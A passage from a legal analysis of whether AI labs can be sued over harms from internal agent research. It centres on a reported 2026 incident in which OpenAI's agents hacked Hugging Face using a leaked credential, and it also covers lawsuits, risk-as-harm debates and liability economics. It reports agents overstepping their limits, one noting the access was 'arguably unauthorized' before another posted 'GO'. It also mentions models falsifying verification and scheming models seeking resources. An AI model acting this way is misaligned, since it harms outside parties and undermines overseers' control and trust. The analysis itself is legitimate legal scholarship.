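OpenAI could ask the court to reduce the damages because of Hugging Face's own mistakes, such as flaws in its software. In California, a claimant's carelessness reduces the award in proportion to the claimant's share of the blame but does not defeat the claim. The Modal customer would probably lose a larger share of its damages than Hugging Face would. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the customer had left its application open so that anyone on the internet could run code on it.

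Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI has described what its agents did as "dangerous actions that no human directed", but the lack of human direction would not be a defence under AB 316. The law does not affect other defences, so OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the attack. AB 316 also creates no new right to sue, so a claimant must still find a tort or a statute that covers the loss.

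### What if the lab had published nothing?

Few claimants will have a detailed public report from the defendant. An outsider hurt by a more secretive lab might know only that the lab's agent broke into their computers. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction doctrine" for such cases. Under this doctrine, if a claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge should let the jury decide whether the developer was careless, even without an expert witness or other evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find for the developer.

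The proposal builds on an old rule of evidence, *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and hit a man in the street. The man did not have to show what the warehouse staff had done wrong, because barrels seldom fall out of windows without carelessness. Many American states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

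Ramakrishnan suggests two possible definitions of a malfunction: injurious behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, or behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or other people. The Hugging Face attack would satisfy both. This approach would mainly help claimants who cannot find an expert to testify. Many independent specialists used to work at the labs and may still own shares in them. Others rely on the labs' permission to study their models and could lose it if they testified against a lab.

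Under one traditional version of *res ipsa loquitur*, the claimant must show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan expects this version to be of little use for AI models, because control is weak evidence of whether a developer was careless. He is probably right about models in customers' hands, but an internal test is closer to the flour barrel case. OpenAI chose the task, removed the safeguards and ran the computers, and no customer was involved. A claimant injured before release might therefore be able to rely on the existing rule, without a court having to adopt a new one.

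The malfunction doctrine would help Hugging Face prove only breach. The biggest obstacle to its claim would remain, which is that negligence law usually doesn't cover the kind of loss it suffered.

### The economic-loss rule

The economic-loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the company that had hired the boat couldn't use it during the repairs. The US Supreme Court held that the company could not recover its loss from the dry dock because the propeller belonged to someone else.

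California's courts take a similar approach. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak from a gas storage site led thousands of households to leave a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and local shops lost customers. The state's Supreme Court held that the shops could not recover lost income from the gas company in negligence.

Ramakrishnan explains the rule with a story about a famous stock trader who trains parrots. One parrot escapes and makes seemingly intelligent remarks about the markets, and a stranger buys shares on its advice and loses money. The trader is not liable, even if he carelessly left the cage open and could have foreseen what happened. As the law stands, a lab whose agent defrauds a stranger is in the same position as the trader, which Ramakrishnan thinks is plainly wrong.

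The rule has exceptions, and the most promising for Hugging Face covers financial loss that follows from damage to the claimant's own property. Hugging Face could say that the agents ran commands on its servers, took control of a machine and altered a private code repository, and that it then had to check everything they might have touched. OpenAI would answer that copying data does not damage it, and that Hugging Face's staff closed the proposed code change before it went into use. It could also quote Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis of the attack. According to Fortune (2026), he said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Courts have disagreed about whether even lost or corrupted data counts as damaged property.

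The leading Californian case on unwanted use of a computer is also discouraging for Hugging Face. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent emails criticising Intel to thousands of its staff through the company's own system, and Intel spent time and effort trying to block them. California's Supreme Court held that this was not trespass to chattels (wrongful interference with someone's movable property), because the emails neither damaged the computers nor stopped them working properly. Hugging Face has a better case than Intel, since the agents took over machines instead of just sending messages to them. But trespass is an intentional tort, and OpenAI would deny that it intended any interference.

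Ramakrishnan discusses a very similar hypothetical, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's online database without destroying anything, and the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Citing *Hamidi*, he concludes that tort law gives the company no remedy.

Hugging Face might have a separate claim for breach of contract, since OpenAI was one of its customers. The claim would depend on the terms of OpenAI's account, and a victim that had never dealt with the lab would not have one.

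Under the economic-loss rule, liability depends on what kind of harm the agents happen to cause. If the same lapses at OpenAI had let agents disable a hospital's equipment and a patient had died, the rule would not have blocked a negligence suit by the family. But Hugging Face, which dealt with more than 17,000 hostile actions, might recover nothing in negligence.

### Computer-access law and intent

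Anti-hacking statutes cover the cost of responding to an attack. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim can sue if unauthorised access has cost it at least $5,000 within a year, and its loss includes the cost of investigating the attack and restoring its systems. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act also lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking it for damage.

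The difficulty for Hugging Face is proving intent. It could probably prove carelessness, but that is not enough under either statute. The usual claim under the federal act requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally, and the California act applies to people who act knowingly. The federal act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design.

On the published evidence, nobody at OpenAI realised before 20 July that its agents were probably behind the break-in. In the agents' recorded reasoning, however, one noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." Another recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A third then posted "GO" on the message channel and set a six-minute deadline. If human employees had written these notes while trying to do their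 jobs, a court could well attribute their knowledge to OpenAI, but no settled rule lets a court attribute an AI agent's reasoning to the company that runs it. AB 316 doesn't supply such a rule, because removing a defence does not prove that the defendant knew something.

A claimant could also argue that OpenAI's staff were wilfully blind, which courts often treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said that a wilfully blind defendant believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. By OpenAI's account, its staff investigated the alerts in June and July and misjudged what they found, which looks more like negligence than wilful blindness. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal emails, which might contradict that account.

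### A duty borrowed from computer-crime law

The hacking statutes cover Hugging Face's loss, but they require proof of intent. A negligence claim would require only proof of carelessness, but negligence law probably doesn't cover this kind of loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that AI developers should owe a duty to take reasonable care against creating and releasing agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Under that duty, Hugging Face would have to show that the agents' conduct matched the federal hacking offence and that OpenAI had been careless, but not that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

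The new duty is deliberately narrow and would apply to developers because of their particular connection to the agent. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid enabling other people's frauds, because it would cover, for example, a programmer who taught a teenager to code and later learned that the teenager had used the skill to steal.

He gives several reasons for it. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against this behaviour, and governments may have regulated less as a result. He also thinks most people would already accept that developers have such a moral duty. Courts have been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care, as they do when they reasonably trust what a chatbot tells them. Finally, the developer created both the agent and its tendency to misbehave.

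Ramakrishnan mainly has released models in mind, and some of his reasons apply better than others to agents used inside a lab. His point about dependence is weak for Hugging Face, which never relied on anything the agents told it. His point about the lab having made the agent is stronger in this setting, because the lab also runs the agent and set its task.

His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which victims of fraud by an investment bank's employee sued the bank for failing to supervise him. Their loss was purely financial, but New York's highest court let the claim go ahead. It stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission in May and taken over a server by early July, so Hugging Face could make the same argument about them.

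A judge would still have to extend the law, and after the gas leak decision a California trial judge might well leave that to a higher court or the legislature. Under present law, Hugging Face could probably prove that OpenAI was careless and that its carelessness led to the break-in. But it would probably lose a negligence claim for response costs alone, unless it persuaded the court that the agents had damaged its property.

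### Why hasn't Hugging Face sued?

Reports differ on what Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said about suing. The Record quotes him on 21 July as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". A week later, he publicly asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyberdefence. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that neither was a lawsuit.

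Delangue's fullest first-hand statement is an interview on 2 August, transcribed in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). When asked whether the attack was a crime, he replied that the company had reported it to the authorities, as it had to, and that cyberattacks "need to stay illegal". He wanted companies to be accountable for the agents they create, but he compared the incident to a leaking dishwasher and said that engineers sometimes make mistakes. He did not say whether he would sue.

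The statements about suing are second-hand. PCWPlus' *Nem perelné az OpenAI-t a Hugging Face, de kártérítést szeretne*, a Hungarian report based on a CNN interview, says that Hugging Face did not intend to sue for now. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that draws on Politico, says that Delangue cited a lack of time and resources for a legal fight. Together they suggest that he chose not to sue for the time being, but neither reports a promise never to sue, and the federal hacking statute gives a victim two years to do so.

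If the second report is right, Delangue's reason had little to do with legal doctrine. A lawsuit would have taken up his staff's time for years, with a real chance of winning nothing, while asking publicly for computing power took almost no time or money.

### LASST's lawsuit

The first lawsuit over the break-in came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that the agents had not hacked. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. According to a CNBC report cited by Constantin, this appears to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

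LASST seeks an injunction, not damages. It alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-access act, but that act lets the owner or lessee of the computer sue, and nobody hacked LASST's computers. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge a business practice for breaking another law. Private claimants under that law can obtain injunctions and the return of money, but not damages.

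According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST's argument for intent relies partly on OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. According to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. The published evidence supports only the narrower claim that some staff had seen agents misbehave inside OpenAI's network and reach the internet. A judge would have to decide whether that amounts to knowing about, or deliberately ignoring, a break-in at another company.

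LASST also has a problem with standing, the requirement that a claimant be affected enough to bring the case. Since 2004, a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. According to The Pulse of NH, LASST says the break-in harmed it because it had to divert resources from its usual work to explain the incident to regulators and the public.

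LASST has a helpful precedent in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which concerned an insurer's policy on referring patients to doctors outside its network. California's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could have standing because it had diverted staff time to countering the policy, provided that the work was not just preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that LASST diverted no resources. The group exists to promote safer technology, and explaining a serious AI incident to regulators looks very much like its ordinary work. The result may depend on whether LASST can identify projects it dropped.

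The terms of the injunction matter as much as standing. LASST asks the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without permission. If OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing in July, the break-in would not have violated such an order. LASST also requests an order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. This request is more important because a court could use the order to require changes in how OpenAI tests its agents. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and other labs to change their development processes.

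OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called the Hugging Face episode "a serious incident" and said the company had taken action in response, but he called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### Florida's request to restrain development

The day before LASST sued, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to restrain OpenAI's development work as part of his existing lawsuit over ChatGPT. He had filed that suit on 1 June, mainly under a state statute on deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. In the original complaint, he accused OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT and releasing it carelessly, and linked it to suicides and mass shootings.

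The September request covers much more than ChatGPT. The National Law Review reports that Uthmeier wants a temporary injunction against developing new AI models unless a third party has approved the safety measures. He cites the attacks on Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Australian website in support.

This is enforcement by a state, so it doesn't need a private claimant with the right kind of loss. But the consumer statute covers practices in trade or commerce, and OpenAI could argue that testing a model it never meant to sell is neither. Uthmeier would also have to explain why a case about what Floridians were told about ChatGPT should lead to an order governing research in California. If a court granted the order, it would affect work inside the lab more directly than damages paid to Hugging Face could.

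As of early October 2026, there appears to be no ruling on either request. None of the organisations whose systems the agents entered appears to have sued for damages.

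## Who can sue when research creates a risk but has hurt no one?

Hugging Face knows what OpenAI's agents did to it, and when. Much of the harm people fear from automated AI research would come later or fall on people nobody can name yet. Whether any of them could sue depends on how the research leads to the harm.

### Four ways research could cause harm

A model could pass a flaw to its successor without anyone noticing. Suppose a model has learned to report that code passed its safety tests when it did not. If the lab uses that model to prepare training data for the next one, the new model could learn to do the same. In a May 2026 METR report that Ramakrishnan quotes, AI companies said they had seen models circumvent constraints and falsify verification. Stix and colleagues worry that a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use its place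 in the research process to gain resources. Ramakrishnan accepts that such scenarios may sound fantastical, but he thinks it would be a grave mistake to dismiss them.

The injury could come years after the mistake. Suppose the lab releases the second model, and a manufacturer uses it to write software for hospital drug pumps. A patient gets an overdose because the model falsely reported that the software was safe. She can trace the flaw to one lab and sue it for careless testing, without working out which model passed the flaw to the other. Her suit would make the lab pay for a research mistake, but only because the lab released the model. Tracing the flaw would be harder if another company had trained its own model on the flawed model's outputs, since both companies' products might then have it.

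Thieves could also steal the weights of an unreleased model. Only the lab would have lost anything until the thieves used the model to attack someone, and they could choose whom to attack and when. Victims who sued the lab for guarding the weights carelessly would first have to show that the attackers used that lab's model. Ramakrishnan describes this difficulty for models that labs release openly. A lab can log what people do with a model it offers through an online service, but anyone who holds the weights, including a thief, can run the model without leaving the lab any record.

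Tort law is best suited to cases where an agent acts outside the lab. As in July 2026, the injury is immediate, the victim is identifiable, and the lab's own records can show where the attack came from. Even then, the loss may be purely financial. Ramakrishnan suggests labs might use internal models to make money directly, for instance by trading on financial markets. If a trading agent distorted a share's price, investors would lose money within minutes, and the economic-loss rule would be an obstacle to a negligence claim.

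Finally, automated research could speed up AI progress so much that society has less time to prepare. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that some acceleration has begun. Stix and colleagues describe an extreme form, an "intelligence explosion" inside one company, which could let that company accumulate power unnoticed and disrupt democratic institutions. The harm would affect nearly everyone and would not occur on any particular day.

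### Why faster progress has no claimant

Suppose hospitals need until 2030 to replace old software that advanced models can break into, but automated research brings such models into general use in 2028 instead of 2031. In 2028, a criminal uses one to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies. The patient's family could sue the criminal, and perhaps the hospital or the company that released the model. To sue a different lab whose internal research sped up the whole field, they would have to argue that it did its research too quickly.

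No recognised legal interest supports that argument. Tort law protects people's bodies, property, reputations and privacy, among other things, but nobody has a right to have a technology arrive slowly. A typewriter manufacturer could not sue the companies that invented word processors for leaving it too little time to adapt. The patient's death is an injury, but the lab contributed to it by making knowledge available sooner, which the law normally encourages.

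Rivals also contribute to the pace. If this lab had gone more slowly, a competitor might have reached the same point four months later. The family would have to prove that the hospital would have been safe by then, but its new software wasn't due until 2030.

Courts have sometimes let people sue without knowing which defendant harmed them. Ramakrishnan cites the example of *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which a woman blamed her tumour on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy but could not identify which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue several manufacturers and held that each could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. But every manufacturer had sold essentially the same drug, and the woman was undoubtedly ill. A court might divide responsibility for AI progress by, say, each lab's computing power, but it would still need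 an injury for which to hold the labs liable.

Climate litigation is a closer comparison. The Alaskan village of Kivalina sued about two dozen energy companies because warming had melted the sea ice that protected its shore from storms. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed the case, partly because the village couldn't trace its loss to any particular company's emissions. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on other grounds. Kivalina could point to land that was falling into the sea, but people who have lost three years in which to prepare have nothing comparable to show a judge.

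Their lawyers might try public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. But in California a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. The more evenly a harm is spread, the fewer people meet this condition. A state attorney general, such as Florida's, does not have to meet it, but would still have to persuade a judge that the public has a right to time and that a lab was unreasonably interfering with it. The lab would reply that faster research also brings medicines sooner. A judge has no good way to weigh lives saved by earlier medicines against lives lost to earlier cyberattacks, especially before either has happened.

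The obstacles to suing over stolen weights or an inherited flaw are mostly problems of evidence, which better records would reduce. But those records would not help a claimant suing over acceleration, even if they proved exactly how many months a lab had saved.

### Can people recover for being put at risk?

The other three kinds of harm eventually produce a victim, but people might want to sue earlier, while they are only at risk. The closest cases involve exposure to toxic chemicals, where someone may wait decades to learn whether they will become ill.

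A leading case is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987). A township ran its landfill so badly that toxic chemicals, including four known carcinogens, got into the wells of 339 residents. A jury awarded them about $15.9 million, including $8.2 million for annual medical examinations to catch cancer and other diseases early. The trial judge had dismissed their claim for damages for the increased risk itself before the jury heard the case.

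The Supreme Court of New Jersey had to decide "at what stage in the evolution of a toxic injury should tort law intercede". It refused to award the residents damages for their increased risk, which their expert could not quantify. But it allowed the cost of medical examinations, which an appeals court had struck out as too speculative. A resident who later developed cancer could bring a new suit, and the time limit would start only when she learned that she had the disease and that someone might be responsible for it. According to Harden (1989), in *Remedies*, the court required a supervised fund to pay for this kind of medical surveillance in later cases.

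Putting a number on the risk does not necessarily help a plaintiff. In *Mauro v. Raymark Industries* (1989), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a man whose lungs already showed signs of asbestos exposure could recover damages for future cancer only if he would probably develop it. Under that rule, a man with a 40% chance of cancer would get nothing for that chance, though he could sue if the cancer appeared.

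Federal law is stricter about medical monitoring. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), a railway pipefitter had spent about an hour of each working day for three years covered in asbestos dust. The railway admitted negligence. His experts put his added risk of death from cancer or another asbestos disease at 1% to 5%. He had no symptoms, and the Court held that he could not recover for his fear of cancer unless he developed symptoms. It also rejected his claim for a lump sum to cover extra check-ups, though it left open a more limited remedy.

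Justice Breyer's majority opinion rests largely on the number of other people in the same position. About 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and he feared "unlimited and unpredictable liability". Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years, or about $34,000. In one large group of asbestos settlements, injured people received about $12,500 on average. If courts awarded money to healthy people first, less might be left for those who later fell ill.

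This reasoning works against anyone who sues over a risk to the whole population. Suppose a lab's research gives each of the world's eight billion people an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The expected toll is eight million deaths, but each person's added risk is a tenth of the lowest figure Buckley's experts gave. Someone who sued for fear of death would do no better in California, where the state's Supreme Court held in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993) that people exposed to carcinogens could not ordinarily recover in negligence for fear of cancer unless they were more likely than not to develop it.

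California allows claims for medical monitoring, and the idea could be useful in a narrower set of AI cases. If a lab's agent has entered a bank's network and may have left a hidden way back in, the bank needs a thorough security check, much as Jackson's residents needed medical examinations. The bank can say when the agent got in, what a sensible expert would look for, and how much the search costs. A court would have to extend the medical monitoring rule from human bodies to computers, despite the economic-loss rule, but the claim would be limited and its cost easy to calculate. Such a claim would not help with a flaw in a successor model, because nobody outside the lab is exposed to the flaw until the lab uses the model on outsiders or releases it.

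### Standing and injunctions

A claimant in federal court must also have standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no business received it during the relevant period. The US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports were sent could claim damages for the false alerts. It reasoned that a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely would not normally have grounds to sue.

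An unreleased model with a dangerous flaw is rather like the unsent credit files in *TransUnion*. That decision does not bind state courts, which set their own rules on standing, but a negligence claimant there must still prove damage.

However, the Supreme Court accepted that a risk can support a request for an injunction if the harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial. LASST's request for an injunction against OpenAI also concerns future harm, though it is based on a state statute.

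Judges have long been able to stop a threatened nuisance before it causes harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying hazardous chemicals partly above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. Experts testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape, and there was also evidence that the chemicals might react and explode. The state's Supreme Court closed the site and made the company dig up and remove the waste because it thought serious harm was highly probable. In a separate opinion, Justice Ryan argued for a more flexible test under which a lower probability would be enough if the possible harm was severe.

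Ryan's version would suit AI research better, since the worst outcomes may be unlikely in any given year. But a judge still needs some basis for estimating the probability. Engineers could examine the ground at Wilsonville and knew how abandoned mines collapse. There is no comparable record of AI research causing catastrophes, and the labs hold most of the relevant evidence.

In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, two men sued to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole or some other runaway effect that would destroy the world. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that this speculative fear did not give them standing to sue. An AI claimant would have better evidence, including the 2026 break-ins and warnings from the labs' own leaders. That evidence would help, but showing that agents can break into a company's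 servers is not enough to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

### Is being put at risk a harm?

Judges usually give practical reasons for refusing to award damages for risk alone, such as the number of potential claimants. Philosophers have disagreed about whether risk alone is a harm. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Did the man harm him?

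Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk harms that person. She distinguishes "outcome harm", such as a wound, from "risk harm", the exposure itself. People have an interest in avoiding risk, and they give up money and convenience to do so. The sleeping stranger was therefore worse off for having the gun pointed at him, even though he was not shot and never felt afraid. Finkelstein also thinks that giving someone a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. A lottery ticket, for example, is worth having before the draw even if it loses.

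Stephen Perry disagrees, notably in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). Saying that the stranger had a one in six chance of dying may mean that about a sixth of such trigger pulls fire a bullet. That figure describes a class of events, and the same event belongs to many classes. Among trigger pulls with that gun's cylinder in that exact position, none fires a bullet. If the cylinder's position had already determined the outcome, the stranger was never going to be shot, and "one in six" only describes what an onlooker didn't know. On this view the stranger suffered no loss, however badly the gunman behaved.

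Perry's argument is a bigger problem for claims about AI than for claims about asbestos. The New Jersey judges in *Ayers* quoted an explanation that radiation "causes" cancer in the sense that an exposed population develops more of it than it otherwise would. Doctors can count those cases, but nobody can compare many worlds in which labs automated their research with many in which they did not, so any figure for the AI risk is a matter of judgement. Still, if risk matters only because of what eventually happens, as Perry holds, it is hard to explain why the stranger would have such a strong complaint if he woke up and saw the gun. Perry can answer that the gunman wronged the stranger without harming him, but a wrong of that kind would not support a negligence claim.

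Even if Finkelstein is right, courts should not necessarily award damages for risk. If a lab paid everyone for a one in a thousand chance of death, it would have a good argument for paying the actual victims much less later, since it had already paid them for the risk. Her point about chances of benefit would also give the lab a defence, because its research offers the same people a chance of better medicines. A court that counted their added risk as a loss would have to count that chance as a gain.

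### Could the lab's own employees sue?

Some people could have claims even if the research harms no one outside the lab. A lab's employees are closest to the research and might be its first victims. Suppose an internal agent is running experiments with a robotic arm and the arm crushes a technician's hand. In California, as in most states, she would usually be limited to workers' compensation, under which the employer's insurance covers injuries at work whether or not anyone was careless. It would pay for her treatment, part of her lost wages and an amount for any permanent disability, but not for pain and suffering. She generally could not sue her employer for negligence, though lawsuits are allowed in narrow cases, such as when an employer makes an injury worse by fraudulently concealing it.

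Workers' compensation gives the lab some reason to keep robotic arms away from people, but almost none to worry about a flaw in a successor model or about stolen weights, because neither is likely to injure staff at work. A right to sue for negligence would also make little difference while everyone was still well. Buckley had that right under a federal statute that lets railway workers sue their employers, and he still lost.

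Employees have a more useful claim if the lab punishes them for objecting. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), an oil company allegedly fired a man for refusing to help fix petrol prices illegally. California's Supreme Court held that he could sue in tort. Workers' compensation does not block such a claim. A researcher fired for refusing to restart a test could seek lost earnings, damages for distress and possibly punitive damages. She would not have to show that the test hurt anyone, but she would have to link her refusal to a public policy found in a constitution, statute or regulation. Refusing to let agents break into other companies' computers would probably qualify, but refusing to work on a lawful project because it was moving too fast probably would not.

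The sums would be small for a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The larger effect would be that staff, less afraid of losing their jobs, would be more likely to report what they see.

### Could shareholders sue?

Shareholders can sue over losses caused by misleading statements about research, even if the research has injured nobody. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor who bought or sold shares can sue a company that deliberately or recklessly misled investors about something important, if the truth later caused a loss. Buyers in a public offering have an easier claim, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue the company over a misleading registration statement without proving fault. Anthropic's Form S-1 is a registration statement. If a lab said in its registration statement that its internal agents were securely isolated when they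 had been escaping for months, investors who bought in the offering could sue once the shares fell.

Investors can sue over a security failure even when no user is known to have been harmed. In 2018, Google staff found a bug in the social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Google found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and it did not tell the public for months. After the news came out, the share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell and investors sued. A federal appeals court let part of the case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled it for $350 million.

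But the investors sued Alphabet for hiding the bug. If Google had announced it immediately, they would have had little basis for a claim. A lab can likewise avoid most securities claims by describing its risks accurately and then continuing to take them. The threat of such suits gives labs a reason to be truthful, which outsiders badly need, but it doesn't directly make an experiment safer. The damages also go to investors, and the company's current shareholders bear whatever insurance doesn't cover.

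Delaware law applies more directly to the research itself. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so their directors owe them a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after *In re Caremark* (1996). Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed after three people died from eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell, whose board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Control of its own models is at least as central to an AI lab as food safety was to Blue Bell.

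*Caremark* claims are still very hard to win. The shareholder must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. Courts also tend to limit the directors' duty to keeping the company within the law, not protecting it from ordinary business risk. After hackers used the software company SolarWinds to get into its customers' systems, shareholders accused its directors of neglecting cybersecurity. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the directors had not let the company break any law.

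A lab whose agents break into other companies is in a different position from SolarWinds, which was itself hacked. Directors who did nothing about repeated reports that agents were entering outsiders' computers would have trouble calling it an ordinary business risk. The published evidence about OpenAI concerns warnings that reached its staff and does not establish what the board knew. Shareholders would have a much weaker case over a flaw in a successor model or over faster progress, since there may be no law for the directors to have ignored.

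Shareholders usually bring a *Caremark* claim on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company, not to the shareholders or anyone the company has hurt. The company must also have lost something, such as the money it paid for a fine or a settlement. Many of a lab's shareholders invested because they want rapid progress, so they are unlikely to sue over research that moves too fast, though they may object to a scandal.

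OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated benefit to the public. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so members of the public who think a lab is neglecting its mission cannot. The shareholders who sue must generally hold at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%.

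Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make directors and officers personally liable to victims if a developer wrongfully causes a catastrophe without having employed independent experts to investigate its risks. People outside the company could then sue those who run it, and their claim would depend on the precautions taken during research, but they could sue only after the catastrophe had happened.

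## Does the prospect of later lawsuits make labs careful now?

A lab that expects to pay for the harm its released models cause has a reason to be careful while it is still building them. This is the best reply to the claim that tort law barely affects research inside labs. In the earlier example, a hospital patient gets an overdose because a model falsely reported that her drug pump's software was safe. If the lab foresees a suit like hers, it has a reason to check the training data that its older models prepare, because fixing a flaw then is cheaper than fixing it after hospitals rely on the model.

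Lawsuits over released models already involve decisions that labs made before release. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, has sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged him. According to court filings that Ramakrishnan cites, the family says OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week so that it could launch a day before a rival. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Staff who plan the next round of tests know that a jury may one day see their schedule as evidence.

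Gabriel Weil adds to this case in a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He argues that the threat of damages makes the labs, which have most of the expertise, find out which precautions work, so the government doesn't have to know. A lab that can't yet make a model safe also has a reason to wait, perhaps for six months, until researchers have better tools for looking inside it. Weil accepts that juries will estimate damages roughly. He thinks this matters little as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, since a lab responds to what it expects to pay on average.

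*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), sets out when the threat of lawsuits is enough to make people careful. It compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI research, knowledge and running costs probably favour liability, since labs know their own models best and courts deal only with accidents that have happened. The other two points favour regulation, because a lab may be unable to pay for a catastrophe and its victims may never learn whom to sue.

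Shavell suggests that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that regulators should directly constrain many activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. In a more mathematical paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he finds that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care, and that using both is generally better.

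### Harms larger than the lab

A lab is judgment-proof when the damages it faces exceed its assets, because it cannot lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) models how this limit affects the care that injurers take.

Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that much care, L the victims' loss and y the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Under strict liability, an injurer who weighs only expected costs minimises x + p(x)y instead if y is smaller than L. Making an accident less likely is then worth less to the injurer than to society, so the injurer takes too little care, or none if y is very small.

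Under negligence, an injurer that takes proper care pays nothing, while under strict liability care only makes payment less likely. Shavell shows that an injurer may therefore take full care under negligence even if it could not pay for all the harm. If its assets are low enough, however, it does better to be careless and risk a judgment it can't pay.

A lab worth $500 billion might plan a research project with a 0.3% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. Better isolation would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance to 0.2%. That would lower the expected harm by $5 billion, so society should want the lab to spend the money. If the lab considers only its own costs, it will spend the money only when that reduces its expected damages by more than $1 billion.

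| Liability rule | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the lab could pay $5tn | $15bn | $10bn | $5bn |
| Strict liability, with $500bn to lose | $1.5bn | $1bn | $0.5bn |
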